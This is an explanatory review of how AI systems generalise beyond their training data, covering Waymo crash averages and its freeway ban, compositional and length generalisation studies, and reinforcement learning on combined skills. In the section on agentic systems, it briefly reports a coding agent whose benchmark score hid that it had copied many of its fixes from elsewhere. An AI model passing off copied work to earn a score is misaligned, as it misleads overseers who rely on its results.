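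The models in these variation tests all date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the numbers do not describe the models of late 2026. Current systems have proved new mathematical results and can probably solve the problem about Alice's sisters. But in 2025 success on hard problems did not guarantee success on easy ones, as the distilled Qwen model shows. Two 2026 models kept most of their success rate on the altered programming tasks of MaxxBench, whereas GPT-4 went from nearly always right to nearly always wrong on the puzzle.

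### Average safety and rare situations

GPT-4's 48% on the puzzle was an average over versions it nearly always solved and versions it nearly always failed. Averages can also hide consistent failures on some cases in deployed systems, where these cases may be so rare that the overall figure looks excellent.

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the company's count, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile, counting only those that a person would typically report to the police (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash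 less often than people*, 2026). Waymo had 1.28 of these crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026).

Waymo's advantage over human drivers varied by city. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports an advantage of 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, in a small sample, Waymo cars crashed slightly more often than human drivers. Human crash rates also differ by city, so these differences do not directly measure how well the software handles each one.

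On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Six days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents, made changes, and gradually brought the rides back from late July. The department said the November closure incident happened "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions" (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). Nobody was hurt in the November incidents, and the cars hit nothing.

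The safety record and the ban are compatible. A car's average crash rate is

Σ pᵢ·rᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of miles it drives in situation i, and rᵢ is its crash rate there. Suppose a car meets some dangerous situation once per million miles and crashes in one of every ten such encounters. This would add 0.1 crashes per million miles, raising Waymo's rate in the independent study from 1.28 to 1.38 and shrinking its advantage from 68% to 66%. The average would hardly move, though few people would accept a one-in-ten chance of a crash at every set of roadworks. The November incidents did not affect the crash rate at all, because there was no collision to count.

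Driving more ordinary miles makes the average more precise but adds little evidence about a situation this rare. At one encounter per million miles, 270 million miles contain about 270 examples, spread over many versions of the software. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher whom Sataua interviewed, says Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so data from its older miles may not apply to the cars now on the road.

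It is also unclear how new the closures were to the system. Waymo had been working on construction zones since May, so its engineers were already familiar with them. The recurrence suggests that the corrections did not carry over to every later closure, but it does not show which part of the system failed. Before California lifts the ban, Waymo has to show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway hazards.

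### Tools, retrieval and asking for help

One remedy is to train the model on more closures. Wang and colleagues argue that researchers working on out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation have concentrated too much on adjusting the model, and should also study systems that respond to unfamiliar inputs in other ways, such as looking something up, running a calculator, splitting the problem into parts, declining to answer or handing over to a person.

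They call such a system agentic only if it diagnoses how an input is unfamiliar, chooses between different responses, has at least one response that uses something outside the model, and checks the result so that it can try again. Software that retrieves documents before every answer does not qualify, because it doesn't choose between responses or check the result.

Wang and colleagues mainly argue that different shifts need different remedies. A system can search for missing facts and use a calculator for exact arithmetic, but an unfamiliar kind of medical image may require adapting the model itself. A doctor's question about a new drug for an unusual group of patients involves several shifts at once, and a system can split the question and treat each part separately. Formally, an agentic system can reach any input that some feasible change to the weights or some use of outside resources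 could handle. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is true by definition. It also describes only what is possible, since an actual system still has to find the right sequence of searches and tool calls.

They answer seven objections and concede two. They withdraw their earlier claim that the agentic approach contains all the older methods, because no choice made during use can replace decisions about training data or network design. They also concede that agentic systems fail in new ways. A search can return the wrong document, a tool can give a wrong result, and errors accumulate. If each of ten steps succeeds 98% of the time, all ten succeed only about 82% of the time. They reply that people can inspect a retrieved document or a tool's output, whereas a model that answers from its weights leaves nothing comparable to check. This helps only if someone does the inspection. The coding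 agent that Jain audited had copied many of its fixes from elsewhere, which the auditors could not tell from its score and found only by examining how it had worked.

Another objection is that few existing systems meet all four conditions. Wang and colleagues accept this and rely on evidence from partial examples, such as retrieval and self-checking, which they say help most on harder and less familiar inputs. This evidence supports the individual components more than the full combination.

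Proponents respond to the complaint that such systems are slow by saying that the extra steps need to run only when the system flags an input as unfamiliar. The benefit then depends on how reliably the system flags unfamiliar inputs. Waymo's cars can already get help from remote staff when they run into trouble. But if the software classifies a closed lane as open, it will not detect a problem to report.

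## Can models handle new combinations of familiar parts?

A closed freeway lane may be a new arrangement of things that a driving system has encountered many times, such as cones, parked trucks and flashing arrows. No data set can contain every arrangement, since even ten objects that can each stand in any of ten places can be arranged in ten billion ways. A system that can work out a new arrangement from the parts does not need an example of each one.

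This ability is compositional generalisation: correct behaviour on unseen combinations of parts that each occurred in training. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, write an input as a list of parts z₁, …, z_K, such as a colour and a shape. The right answer is then

f(z₁, …, z_K) = C(φ₁(z₁), …, φ_K(z_K))

where each φ turns one part into its contribution, and C is the rule that combines the contributions. For the test to be compositional, the training and test combinations must not overlap, a condition that Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, make central to their definition.

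### From Fodor and Pylyshyn to SCAN

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". A system that manipulates symbols has this ability automatically, because it applies the same rule whichever name comes first, but nothing guarantees that a neural network will have it. According to *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026), Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that a network could match this ability only by implementing a symbol system internally. Experiments over the next three decades were inconclusive, according to *Jump to better conclusions* (2018).

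*Generalization without systematicity* (2017), by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, introduced SCAN, a set of about 20,000 commands in simplified English that made the question easier to test. A network has to translate a command such as "jump twice" into the actions JUMP JUMP. When Lake and Baroni split the commands at random between training and testing, their best network got 99.8% of the test commands right. They then trained networks on "jump" only as a command on its own, but on "walk", "run" and "look" in all their combinations. The best network got 1.2% of the new commands containing "jump" right. In a separate test, on commands that needed longer action sequences than any in training, the best network scored 20.8%.

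The "jump" test is less clear-cut than its score suggests. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) observes that the biases the networks memorised were present in the training data. Those data are fully consistent with a language in which "jump" never combines with other words. People who learn a new verb, "dax", will readily say "dax twice" because they assume that it works like other verbs. A follow-up, *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), therefore tested new arrangements of words that the network already knew in combination, such as "jump around right". The networks generalised considerably more often, but according to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), the follow-up still concluded that they did not learn compositionally.

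Later tests used more natural language. In COGS, which Kim and Linzen published in 2020, a network translates English sentences into a formal representation of their meaning. The word "hedgehog" might appear only as the subject of a sentence in training, then as the object in the test. Accuracy was 96–99% on familiar kinds of sentence and 16–35% on the new ones. In CFQ, from Keysers and colleagues, a network turns questions about films and people into database queries. The hardest ways of splitting the data keep the elementary parts equally common in training and test but make their combinations as different as possible. The standard networks of the time scored above 95% on random splits and below 20% on these.

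In 2023 Lake and Baroni reported a method called meta-learning for compositionality, which trains a network directly to combine familiar parts in new ways. The network practises on a long series of small invented languages. In each, it sees a few commands with their outputs and has to carry out a new command. Word meanings change from one language to the next, so memorising them doesn't help. The trained network did about as well as people on such puzzles, made some of the same errors, and got more than 99% of SCAN's "jump" commands right. But it failed every command that needed a longer output than any in its training, so it had learned the kind of recombination it practised rather than a general ability to compose.

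All these networks are small by current standards. In 2022 Google researchers reported that a large language model solved at least 99% of SCAN when the prompt showed how to break commands into simpler ones. SCAN had been on the web for years by then, so the model may have benefited from seeing it during training. The older networks' scores are weak evidence of what current models can do, but they raised the question of what a learner needs to succeed.

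### Nineteen combinations out of a hundred

Suppose a workshop sells ornaments in 10 colours and 10 shapes, and the price is the cost of the colour plus the cost of the shape. There are 100 combinations. A red disc costs £5, a blue disc £7 and a red star £9. The blue star must then cost 7 + 9 − 5 = £11. In general, with red as the reference colour c₁ and the disc as the reference shape s₁,

f(c, s) = f(c, s₁) + f(c₁, s) − f(c₁, s₁)

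The formula needs the prices of the disc in all ten colours and of all ten shapes in red. The red disc is in both lists, so 19 prices determine all 100. Fewer would not be enough, because there are 20 unknown costs, and the only way to change them without changing any price is to take the same amount off every colour and add it to every shape.

The 19 have to be well chosen. A price list could cover 50 combinations, pairing each of the first five colours with each of the first five shapes, and each of the last five colours with each of the last five shapes. Adding £1 to each of the last five colours and taking £1 off each of the last five shapes would leave those 50 prices the same but change the other 50, so the other 50 can't be worked out from the list.

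Now suppose blue stars need a second coat of paint, which costs £3. The true price is £14, but the formula still gives £11, and nothing in the 19 known prices reveals the error. If every combination can have its own surcharge, the known prices don't determine any of the other 81, so every price has to be listed. But an interaction isn't a problem if it follows a known rule. If the colour multiplies the price of the shape instead of adding to it, the blue star costs 7 × 9 / 5 = £12.60, and 19 prices are still enough.

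### When one part hides another

Wiedemer and colleagues prove a much more general version of this result. Their example is a picture of two simple shapes, or sprites, each with its own position, form, size and colour. One sprite can cover the other, so the image is not a sum of two images. They assume the model has the right rule of combination built in, and that everything is smooth enough to differentiate. A model that fits the training distribution perfectly is then also right on every new combination if the training data meet two main conditions and a technical one about a starting point. First, each setting of each sprite must occur somewhere in training. Second, the data must show how every aspect of a sprite affects the image. The second condition fails if the front sprite always covers the same half of the back one, because the hidden half never appears, however much data there is.

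They tested this by training networks to draw the picture from a list of the sprites' properties. In the main training set, one sprite varied at a time while the other kept a base form. The front sprite had two base forms, so every part of the back sprite was visible at least once. The scores below are R², which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for always drawing the average image, and negative for anything worse.

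| Network and training set | Familiar combinations | All combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, one sprite varies | 0.948 | −0.500 |
| Built-in rule, one sprite varies | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| Built-in rule, some positions missing | 0.954 | 0.895 |
| Built-in rule, back sprite partly hidden | 0.867 | 0.589 |

The ordinary network fitted its training data about as well as the other model but failed completely outside it. Lack of capacity did not cause the failure, because the same network could draw the full range of combinations when trained on a random sample of them. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since a variant with transparent sprites still scored 0.979 despite violating the second condition whatever the training data.

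The theorem assumes that the rule of combination is known. That is realistic for objects in a scene or instruments in a recording, where the rule is roughly known. Wiedemer and colleagues acknowledge that in language, a model has to learn the rule.

### Can an ordinary network learn the rule?

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, show that scaling can enable a network to handle new combinations of familiar parts, at least in artificial tasks. They start with a set of modules, for example 16, each a table of weights. They add the weights of three modules to produce a small network, then train a second network to reproduce its outputs. The second network is a plain one with no built-in notion of modules. It receives an input and a description of the chosen modules, and is tested on combinations that were not in its training data.

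Success on new combinations improved as the number of training tasks grew, and the number needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Larger networks also did better, given enough tasks, although this was not guaranteed because they can also memorise more. Redhardt and colleagues prove that a network can approximate the whole family of tasks with a number of neurons that rises only in proportion to the number of modules, while memorising every task takes a number that rises exponentially. The proof does not show that training will find the smaller solution.

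The learner's success depended heavily on how training covered the modules. It failed on modules it had never seen and did worse on those it had rarely seen. It also failed when training split the modules into groups that never mixed, just as the 50 badly chosen prices did not determine the other 50. Having a few especially common modules did no harm.

In the networks that succeeded, a simple weighted sum of the hidden activations, the numbers passed between layers, could recover the parts of a task, or modules. This held even when the task description was hard to decode. In one version, the learner received only example inputs and outputs. A weighted sum of these examples predicted the modules worse than guessing their average would have (R² = −0.23), but a weighted sum of third-layer activations predicted them well (R² = 0.90), and the learner scored 0.97 on new tasks. Networks that failed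 often lost the information about the modules as it passed through their layers, even when the input listed the modules explicitly.

The same pattern appeared in four image generators, which had to draw scenes such as a panda in a Hawaiian shirt with melons for eyes. The better a weighted sum could recover the requested items from a generator's activations, the more often the picture was right. This relationship accounted for 49% to 76% of the variation in accuracy across types of prompt. It may partly reflect how hard the prompts were, because the same types tended to be hard for all four generators.

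### More examples or more combinations?

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, are more pessimistic about scale. They trained an image classifier, ResNet-50, to name two attributes of a picture, such as colour and shape. Each attribute had n possible values, and each value appeared in k combinations during training. With n = 3 and k = 2, the classifier saw six of the nine combinations and was nearly always right on those. They report that accuracy fell by 27 to 95% on unseen combinations, depending on the data. Accuracy on orientation fell by only 3% in one data set, while accuracy on coloured digits fell by about 78%.

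Training on four times as many images hardly helped, and drops of 60 to 80% remained. But this experiment used k = 1, so each colour appeared with only one shape. A classifier that infers the colour from the shape is then right on every training image, and more images of the same three combinations would not correct it. The result confirms that more images cannot replace missing combinations, but it is little evidence of how much they help when the combinations are informative.

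More values and more combinations per value did help. When training included less than about 10% of the combinations, the classifiers relied on accidental features and did no better than chance on new combinations. With 25% to 75% of the combinations, they scored 60 to 80%. With more than 75%, they scored above 90% on most data sets, and their internal representation of an image was close to the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector.

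Uselis and colleagues also prove that two combinations per value are enough to classify all the others if a network's features already have this additive form and the colour and shape vectors are sufficiently independent of one another. For ten colours and ten shapes, that means 20 combinations, close to the 19 in the workshop. A classifier that had to learn the features from pixels needed far more. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) treats additive structure as a requirement for generalising to new combinations, with the directions for colour at right angles to those for shape.

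The titles of the two 2025 papers on scaling seem to conflict because the studies scaled different things. Redhardt and colleagues increased the number of distinct combinations, whereas Uselis and colleagues found no benefit from more images of the same combinations. Both found that variety helps, but their networks needed different amounts of it. Redhardt and colleagues held out as many as 99.9% of the possible tasks in some experiments, while Uselis's image classifiers became reliable only after seeing most of the grid. One likely reason is that Redhardt's learners received a description that identified the modules, while the classifiers had to identify the parts from pixels. The number of possible combinations also differed greatly, and this matters because a small share of a million tasks can show each module in many contexts, while a third of a nine-cell grid shows each value in only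 one.

Giving each attribute its own part of the network is another way to reduce the need for data. Camposampiero and colleagues trained more than 5,000 image models and varied how many attributes a test image could share with its nearest training example. Accuracy was generally higher when the images could share more attributes. On two of the data sets, most models were nearly perfect when test images could share all but one attribute with a training image, but struggled when some shared only one. Separate networks for each attribute beat the best conventional design by 21 points on average, but made the model several times larger. Separating only the first layer added at most 16% to a small ResNet's size and raised its average accuracy on new combinations by 23 points. On a set of abstract puzzle images, its accuracy rose from 11% to 66%. The designer has to know which attributes matter,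 and most scores were still far from perfect.

### What substitution can and cannot reach

A learner can also handle some new combinations without any notion of parts, by swapping pieces that have behaved alike. Suppose a model has been trained on examples in which "Anna's mother" and "Ben's aunt" have the same birthplace and the same employer. If the training data also gives the age of Anna's mother, the model can guess that Ben's aunt is the same age. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) defines two fragments as equivalent if they have appeared in at least k identical contexts and led to the same answer as each other every time. The coverage of a data set is every input that a chain of such swaps can reach from a training example.

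To isolate this mechanism, they trained small language models on made-up facts of the form f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃), where both functions were random tables over 50 symbols. Success on a new combination depended on how many shared contexts supported the necessary swap. One shared context was enough in principle, and 5,000 training examples provided at least one for every test case, but the models reached full accuracy only at around 20,000 examples. On questions outside this coverage, the models stayed at chance, about 1 in 50. No learner could have done better, because those questions depended on a random table entry that never appeared in training.

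The amount of data needed for complete success grew as the number of symbols to the power 2.26, so doubling the symbols multiplied it by almost five. The exponent was practically the same for models with 68 million and 1.5 billion weights. In a three-step version of the task, writing out the intermediate result, as in a chain of thought, lowered the exponent from 2.58 to 1.76, so doubling the symbols required about 3.4 times the data instead of 6.

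Chain of thought did not fix a problem that Chang and colleagues call path ambiguity. It arises when x₂ affects the answer both directly and through the intermediate result. Two fragments with the same intermediate result are then interchangeable only if they also share x₂. The models formed a separate internal code for each case. One model reached 96% accuracy, but only after 36,000 passes through nearly all the possible combinations.

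Substitution would not have solved SCAN's "jump" test. "Walk" and "jump" have similar grammar but call for different actions, so they are never equivalent in this sense. To pass the test, a model needs the more abstract rule that "twice" affects every verb in the same way. Chang and colleagues deliberately removed such regularities by using random tables. Real tasks are full of them, so coverage limits only what a model can do by substitution.

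### Analogy at a finer level

The blue star's second coat looked unpredictable because the workshop described its stock only by colour and shape. If the workshop knows that blue paint is thin, and has learned from yellow stars that thin paints need two coats on sharp edges, it can predict the surcharge without ever having painted a blue star. *Learning by Analogy* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents a causal theory based on this idea. Its example is a model that has seen chickens eating rice but never a peacock doing so. Both birds have beaks, and the interaction that matters is between beak and rice.

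In their theory, broad concepts such as "peacock" cause finer ones such as "beak" and "colourful tail", which in turn cause the image. Each step is a separate mechanism that stays the same across contexts. A model can handle a new combination if each mechanism's inputs fall within a range that some training combination covered. Different training combinations can cover different mechanisms. For example, chickens eating rice can cover one and peacocks standing still another. Unlike in the additive theories, the mechanisms can be arbitrarily complicated. The condition is easier to meet when each mechanism has fewer inputs.

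Kong and colleagues also prove that a learner can recover these hidden concepts from captioned images, but only under strong assumptions. For example, concepts on the same level must not influence one another directly, and the image must preserve all the information about them.

They then modified an image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, to move from broad to fine descriptions while generating an image, and to keep the regions for different concepts apart. Its score on 1,065 complex prompts rose from 63.2 to 79.3. An earlier upgrade of the same generator, which also had a stronger text encoder, had reached 74.9, so the new ideas account for at most part of the gain. Removing the rule that keeps concepts apart lowered some scores but slightly raised those for objects and for relations between them. The prompts also test complicated scenes in general, rather than combinations known to be missing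 from the training images. So although the theory explains how analogy could work, the experiment is only weak evidence that the generator used it.

### Orderly representations, unreliable behaviour

A simple sum of word vectors cannot represent a sentence, because "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would get the same total. McCoy and colleagues tested whether networks solve this by pairing each word with its role. Their formula gives each word a vector f and each role, such as subject or object, a vector r. It multiplies every entry of f by every entry of r, adds up the results for all the pairs in the sentence, and applies one linear transformation to the total:

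W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

They fitted this formula to the activations of many networks, including GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI. When they replaced the model's representation of its input with the formula's output, the model's accuracy on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar fell by at most 2.4 points on average. They also edited the representation. After they moved "clever" from the object to the subject, the model usually answered as if the spy were clever instead of the poet. Across 31 kinds of edit, the intended change occurred 90% of the time.

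The formula even worked for pairs of letter and position that were left out when fitting it. For example, when it was fitted without any list that had C in third place, it still predicted the representation of such lists in most networks. That would be impossible if the networks stored each pair as an unrelated item.

This makes failures like the one with "hedgehog" puzzling, because a network that represents words and roles separately should be able to handle a known word in a new role. McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may develop orderly representations only for combinations that appear in training. They illustrate this with word2vec, an older system that stores a vector for each word in a lookup table. Its vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to its vector for "queen". But if "queen" had never occurred in the training data, training would not have moved its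 vector to the right place, even if the vectors for the other words were well organised.

So far this is a thought experiment, and McCoy and colleagues leave open whether anything similar happens in the networks they studied, a question for future work. Their own test with missing pairs does not settle it, because they withheld the pairs only from the formula, not from the networks' training.

The vision experiments offer some indirect support. Uselis and colleagues measured additive structure over the whole grid, including combinations absent from training, and found that it became strong only after the classifiers had been trained on most of the grid. Redhardt and colleagues found that the parts of new tasks were hard to read in networks that failed on those tasks. In both cases, structure among familiar combinations did not automatically extend to new ones. A direct test would be to withhold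 certain pairs of word and role from a language model's training and check whether its activations for those pairs match the formula fitted to the rest.

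## Can models solve longer problems, or combine skills they learned separately?

Lake and Baroni's 2023 network could recombine familiar words but could not produce outputs longer than those in its training data. This seems odd at first, because a longer problem need not contain anything new. Someone who can add three-digit numbers can add thirty-digit ones by repeating the same steps. Researchers use the term "length generalisation" for the ability to solve problems longer than any in training.

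Much larger models have the same weakness. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, trained two language models with 7 and 8 billion weights to imitate the answers to SCAN's shorter commands. The models got 18% and 12% of the longer commands right, no better than Lake and Baroni's best network in 2017. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct outputs, raised both scores to about 23%.

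### Why length is hard

One obstacle to solving longer problems is how models represent the position of words. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks in which each word fragment collects information from the others through a weighted average called attention. Attention ignores word order, so designers add a signal for position. Some early transformers learned a separate vector for each position. If such a model was trained on texts of 1,000 fragments, its vector for position 1,001 is untrained. Rotary encoding, now common, rotates each fragment's internal vectors by an angle proportional to its position, so attention depends on the distance between two fragments. This method can encode any distance, but the model has not been trained to use distances longer than those in its training texts.

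A model may also have learned a shortcut that works only at short lengths. Suppose it has to copy a string of letters. It can look at the last letter it wrote, find that letter in the original, and write whatever came next. This works as long as no letter occurs twice. Three random letters are all different 89% of the time, so a model trained on short strings can do well without learning a better method. Twenty random letters are all different only about 0.003% of the time, and with more than 26 letters a repeat is certain.

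Errors also compound over longer solutions. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the model never corrects a mistake, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, a model gets about 37% of 100-step solutions right and 0.7% of 500-step solutions. To get 90% of 100-step solutions right, it needs about 99.9% accuracy per step.

The formula assumes that a model works the same way on long problems as on short ones, but *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found otherwise. The researchers generated mathematics problems from templates with adjustable complexity and gave them to four reasoning models from early 2025. Accuracy fell from near-perfect towards zero as complexity rose. For problems about finding the rank of a matrix, they had another model label each line of DeepSeek-R1's wrong solutions. Calculation made up about 65% of the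 text at the lowest complexity and less than 40% at the highest, while guesses about the answer took up a larger share. The remaining calculations were more accurate than those on easy problems. Arithmetic errors therefore can't explain the whole decline in accuracy, because the model was also calculating less.

Long reasoning can also lead a model to abandon a correct answer. This happened in about 38% of the wrong responses at the lowest complexity.

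### Which algorithms carry over to longer inputs?

Transformers can extend some procedures to longer inputs than they were trained on, and there is a partial theory of which ones. It builds on RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to what a transformer's layers can compute. In 2023 Hattie Zhou and colleagues proposed RASP-L, a restricted version that leaves out operations that are hard for transformers to learn, especially arithmetic on positions. They conjectured that a transformer tends to generalise to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training examples are varied enough to rule out simpler programs that work only on short inputs.

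Copying a string of letters illustrates the conjecture. If no letter repeats, a short program can copy a string of any length by finding the last letter it wrote in the original string and outputting the letter that follows. If letters repeat, the program has to keep track of positions, which is difficult in RASP-L. In the experiments, transformers could copy strings longer than those they were trained on when the letters were all different, but not when letters could repeat.

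The format of a problem matters for the same reason. In ordinary addition, the first digit of the answer can depend on a carry from the far end. For example, 9,999 + 1 is 10,000, but 9,998 + 1 is 9,999. If the model writes the answer backwards, it can work out each digit from only two digits and a carry, and if the digits are labelled with their places, it doesn't have to count positions. With both changes, models generalised much better to longer numbers. A chain of thought can help in a similar way, because the program only has to produce the next step. To decide whether a string has an even number of 1s, for example, a model that writes a running tally needs only the last tally and the next digit at each step.

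In 2024 Xinting Huang and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture for an idealised learner, which chooses the simplest transformer that fits all inputs up to some length. For tasks that a related language can express, this learner gets longer inputs right once its training inputs are long enough. The theorem does not give the length required, and ordinary training may not find the simplest transformer.

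### Longer routes on a familiar map

*Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* (Tong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that separates several of these causes. Each map was a grid of junctions with some roads blocked. A small transformer was given two junctions and had to write the shortest route between them as a string of compass directions. It first trained on random walks over all the maps, from which it could learn which junctions were next to each other, and then on shortest routes from only one map. The random walks were much longer than the routes, so unfamiliar positions in the sequence are unlikely to explain the model's failures.

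The model found more than 90% of the shortest routes on other maps when these routes were no longer than the ones in training. It had seen random walks on these maps but no shortest routes, so it had learned a way of finding routes that did not depend on the particular junctions. But its accuracy dropped on longer routes.

Tong and colleagues tested whether compounding error was responsible by cutting each long route into two pieces, both within the training length, and giving the model the pieces as separate problems.

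| | 21–30 steps | 31–40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whole route correct | 77% | 53% |
| Both pieces correct, as separate problems | 85% | 80% |
| Whole route correct, when both pieces were | 81% | 59% |

The model failed on 41% of the longest routes whose two pieces it could solve. Compounding error alone doesn't explain this, because if it were the only problem, the model would solve a whole route about as often as it solves both pieces. Tong and colleagues call this recursive instability, a term that describes the failure but doesn't explain what goes wrong inside the network.

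Neither RL nor extra computation during use removed the limit. The model trained by imitation got worse when training went on too long, while the RL model stayed stable for 20 passes through the data but never beat the best imitation-trained model. Sampling ten routes and keeping the most common or the shortest raised accuracy, but accuracy still fell with length.

Adding routes of 32 and 34 steps, about 1% of the training data, raised accuracy on 30-step routes to nearly 90%. Routes of 22 and 24 steps helped little even at 12% of the data, and routes of 80 steps made performance worse. The 32- and 34-step examples are longer than the 30-step test routes, however, so the improvement doesn't show that the model can solve routes longer than any it trained on.

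The models in this study were small and wrote the route without reasoning first. Writing out a search might make longer routes easier, just as keeping a running tally makes counting easier. The result is strong evidence that a model that has mastered the parts of a problem may still fail at the whole, but it is weaker evidence about models that reason at length.

### Does reinforcement learning teach new combinations?

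Developers now rely heavily on RL to teach reasoning. In the most common method, GRPO, a model answers the same question several times and a program marks each answer right or wrong. Training then makes answers more likely if they scored above the group's average and less likely if they scored below it. When every attempt fails, the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from that question. This has led to a dispute about whether RL can produce skills that the model did not already have.

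Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, present the sceptical case as a theorem. Let Q be the starting model's chance of answering a question correctly, and let β be the strength of the penalty for moving away from that model. The best policy under this penalty answers correctly with probability

aQ / (1 − Q + aQ), where a = e^(1/β)

With β = 0.1, a is about 22,000, so a chance of one in a thousand becomes 96%, a chance of one in a billion becomes one in 45,000, and a chance of zero stays zero. In experiments with small transformers trained from scratch on strings of letters, RL helped on new tasks only when the tasks overlapped substantially with the pretraining data.

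The theorem is less restrictive than it looks because it treats each question separately. A network uses the same weights for all questions, so success on easy ones can change its behaviour on hard ones. The dispute is about how far such changes reach, which the theorem does not cover.

OMEGA provides experimental evidence for the sceptics. Sun and colleagues used RL to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on pairs of skills, teaching each skill separately, and then tested it on problems that need both. For example, they trained it to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and to find the roots of a polynomial, then tested whether it could find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. Training often greatly improved the separate skills. Accuracy on problems about rotating polygons, for instance, rose by nearly 70 percentage points from 13%. But accuracy on the combined problems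 mostly rose by about 6 points or less, and it did not rise at all for the polynomials.

Other test problems looked familiar but needed a new strategy. In training, the model could solve a polynomial equation by trying out fractions. In the test, it might face x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0, where no fraction works but substituting x = t − 2/t gives a quadratic equation in t⁵. Accuracy on such problems stayed near zero in most settings. In one setting where the model scored 70% before RL, RL lowered its score by 30 points, apparently by strengthening the familiar method.

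Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, reached the opposite conclusion. They invented functions that transform strings, taught a language model what each one does, and then used RL on problems that apply one function to the output of another. The model learned to handle longer chains and pairs it had not practised. Its accuracy on chains of three functions rose from near zero to 30%, and on chains of four to 15%. The ability carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations. Ordinary next-word training on the same data had none of these effects.

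Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used the number game Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers with +, −, × and ÷ to reach a target. They withheld every puzzle with a solution of the form A/B + C, such as 8/2 + 5 = 9, and all the four-number extensions of this form. After RL on the other puzzles, the model solved the withheld kinds too. Before RL, it could write such expressions but very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times the training budget, so RL had taught it when to use them.

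The shape of an expression mattered as much as its length. For A/(B − C/D), the model has to write "A/" before it has worked out the bracket. The smallest model was correct 61% of the time when it wrote a division with one number on the left and three on the right, 77% with three on the left and one on the right, and 88% with two on each side.

### What the models practised

Differences in what the models practised during RL explain much of the disagreement between the studies. OMEGA, the leading negative study, trained skills separately and tested them together. Yuan and colleagues, who ran the leading positive study, trained on pairs of functions and tested on longer chains. They also tried RL on single functions alone, and report in their summary that the model then excelled at those functions but could not combine them, which agrees with OMEGA's result.

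In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of the same model with the same reward and number of training steps, varying only the problems. They trained one version on single operations on data structures, such as inserting a number into a list, and the other on sequences in which each operation acts on the result of the one before. They used problems of size 5 to 10 for training and tested on sizes up to 30.

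Practising sequences of operations improved performance on sequences and was about as good for single operations as practising those alone, which gave little or no gain on sequences. The advantage of practising sequences was modest when a sequence repeated one operation, larger when insertions alternated with deletions, and largest when the model had to work along several branches and then merge the results. On these branching problems, the model that had practised single operations was near perfect at each one but fell to almost zero on whole problems. The model that had practised whole problems did much better, though it also declined sharply as the problems grew.

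He and colleagues give two reasons. Errors compound over a sequence of operations, and the model reaches intermediate states that it never saw when practising the operations one at a time. For example, someone who practises inserting numbers into tidy lists may never see the lists that ten earlier operations produce.

*Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses the same principle to improve real models. It joins existing mathematics problems so that the answer to one becomes a quantity in the next. In one example, X is the sum of the solutions of |2n − 7| = 3, which is 7. A linking sentence defines Y as 6 less than X, and Y replaces a number in the next problem. RL on such pairs helped even with ordinary problems. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, a model with 4 billion weights scored 30.5%, compared with 23.3% after RL on the original problems.

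Practising combinations is not always enough. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes using RL to train a model on chains of calculations with three to five parts. It reports large gains when the model had first imitated solutions to two-part chains. Without those examples, RL gave no improvement, although the model could do every part separately. This conflicts with the result of Yuan and colleagues, whose model learned to combine functions during RL itself.

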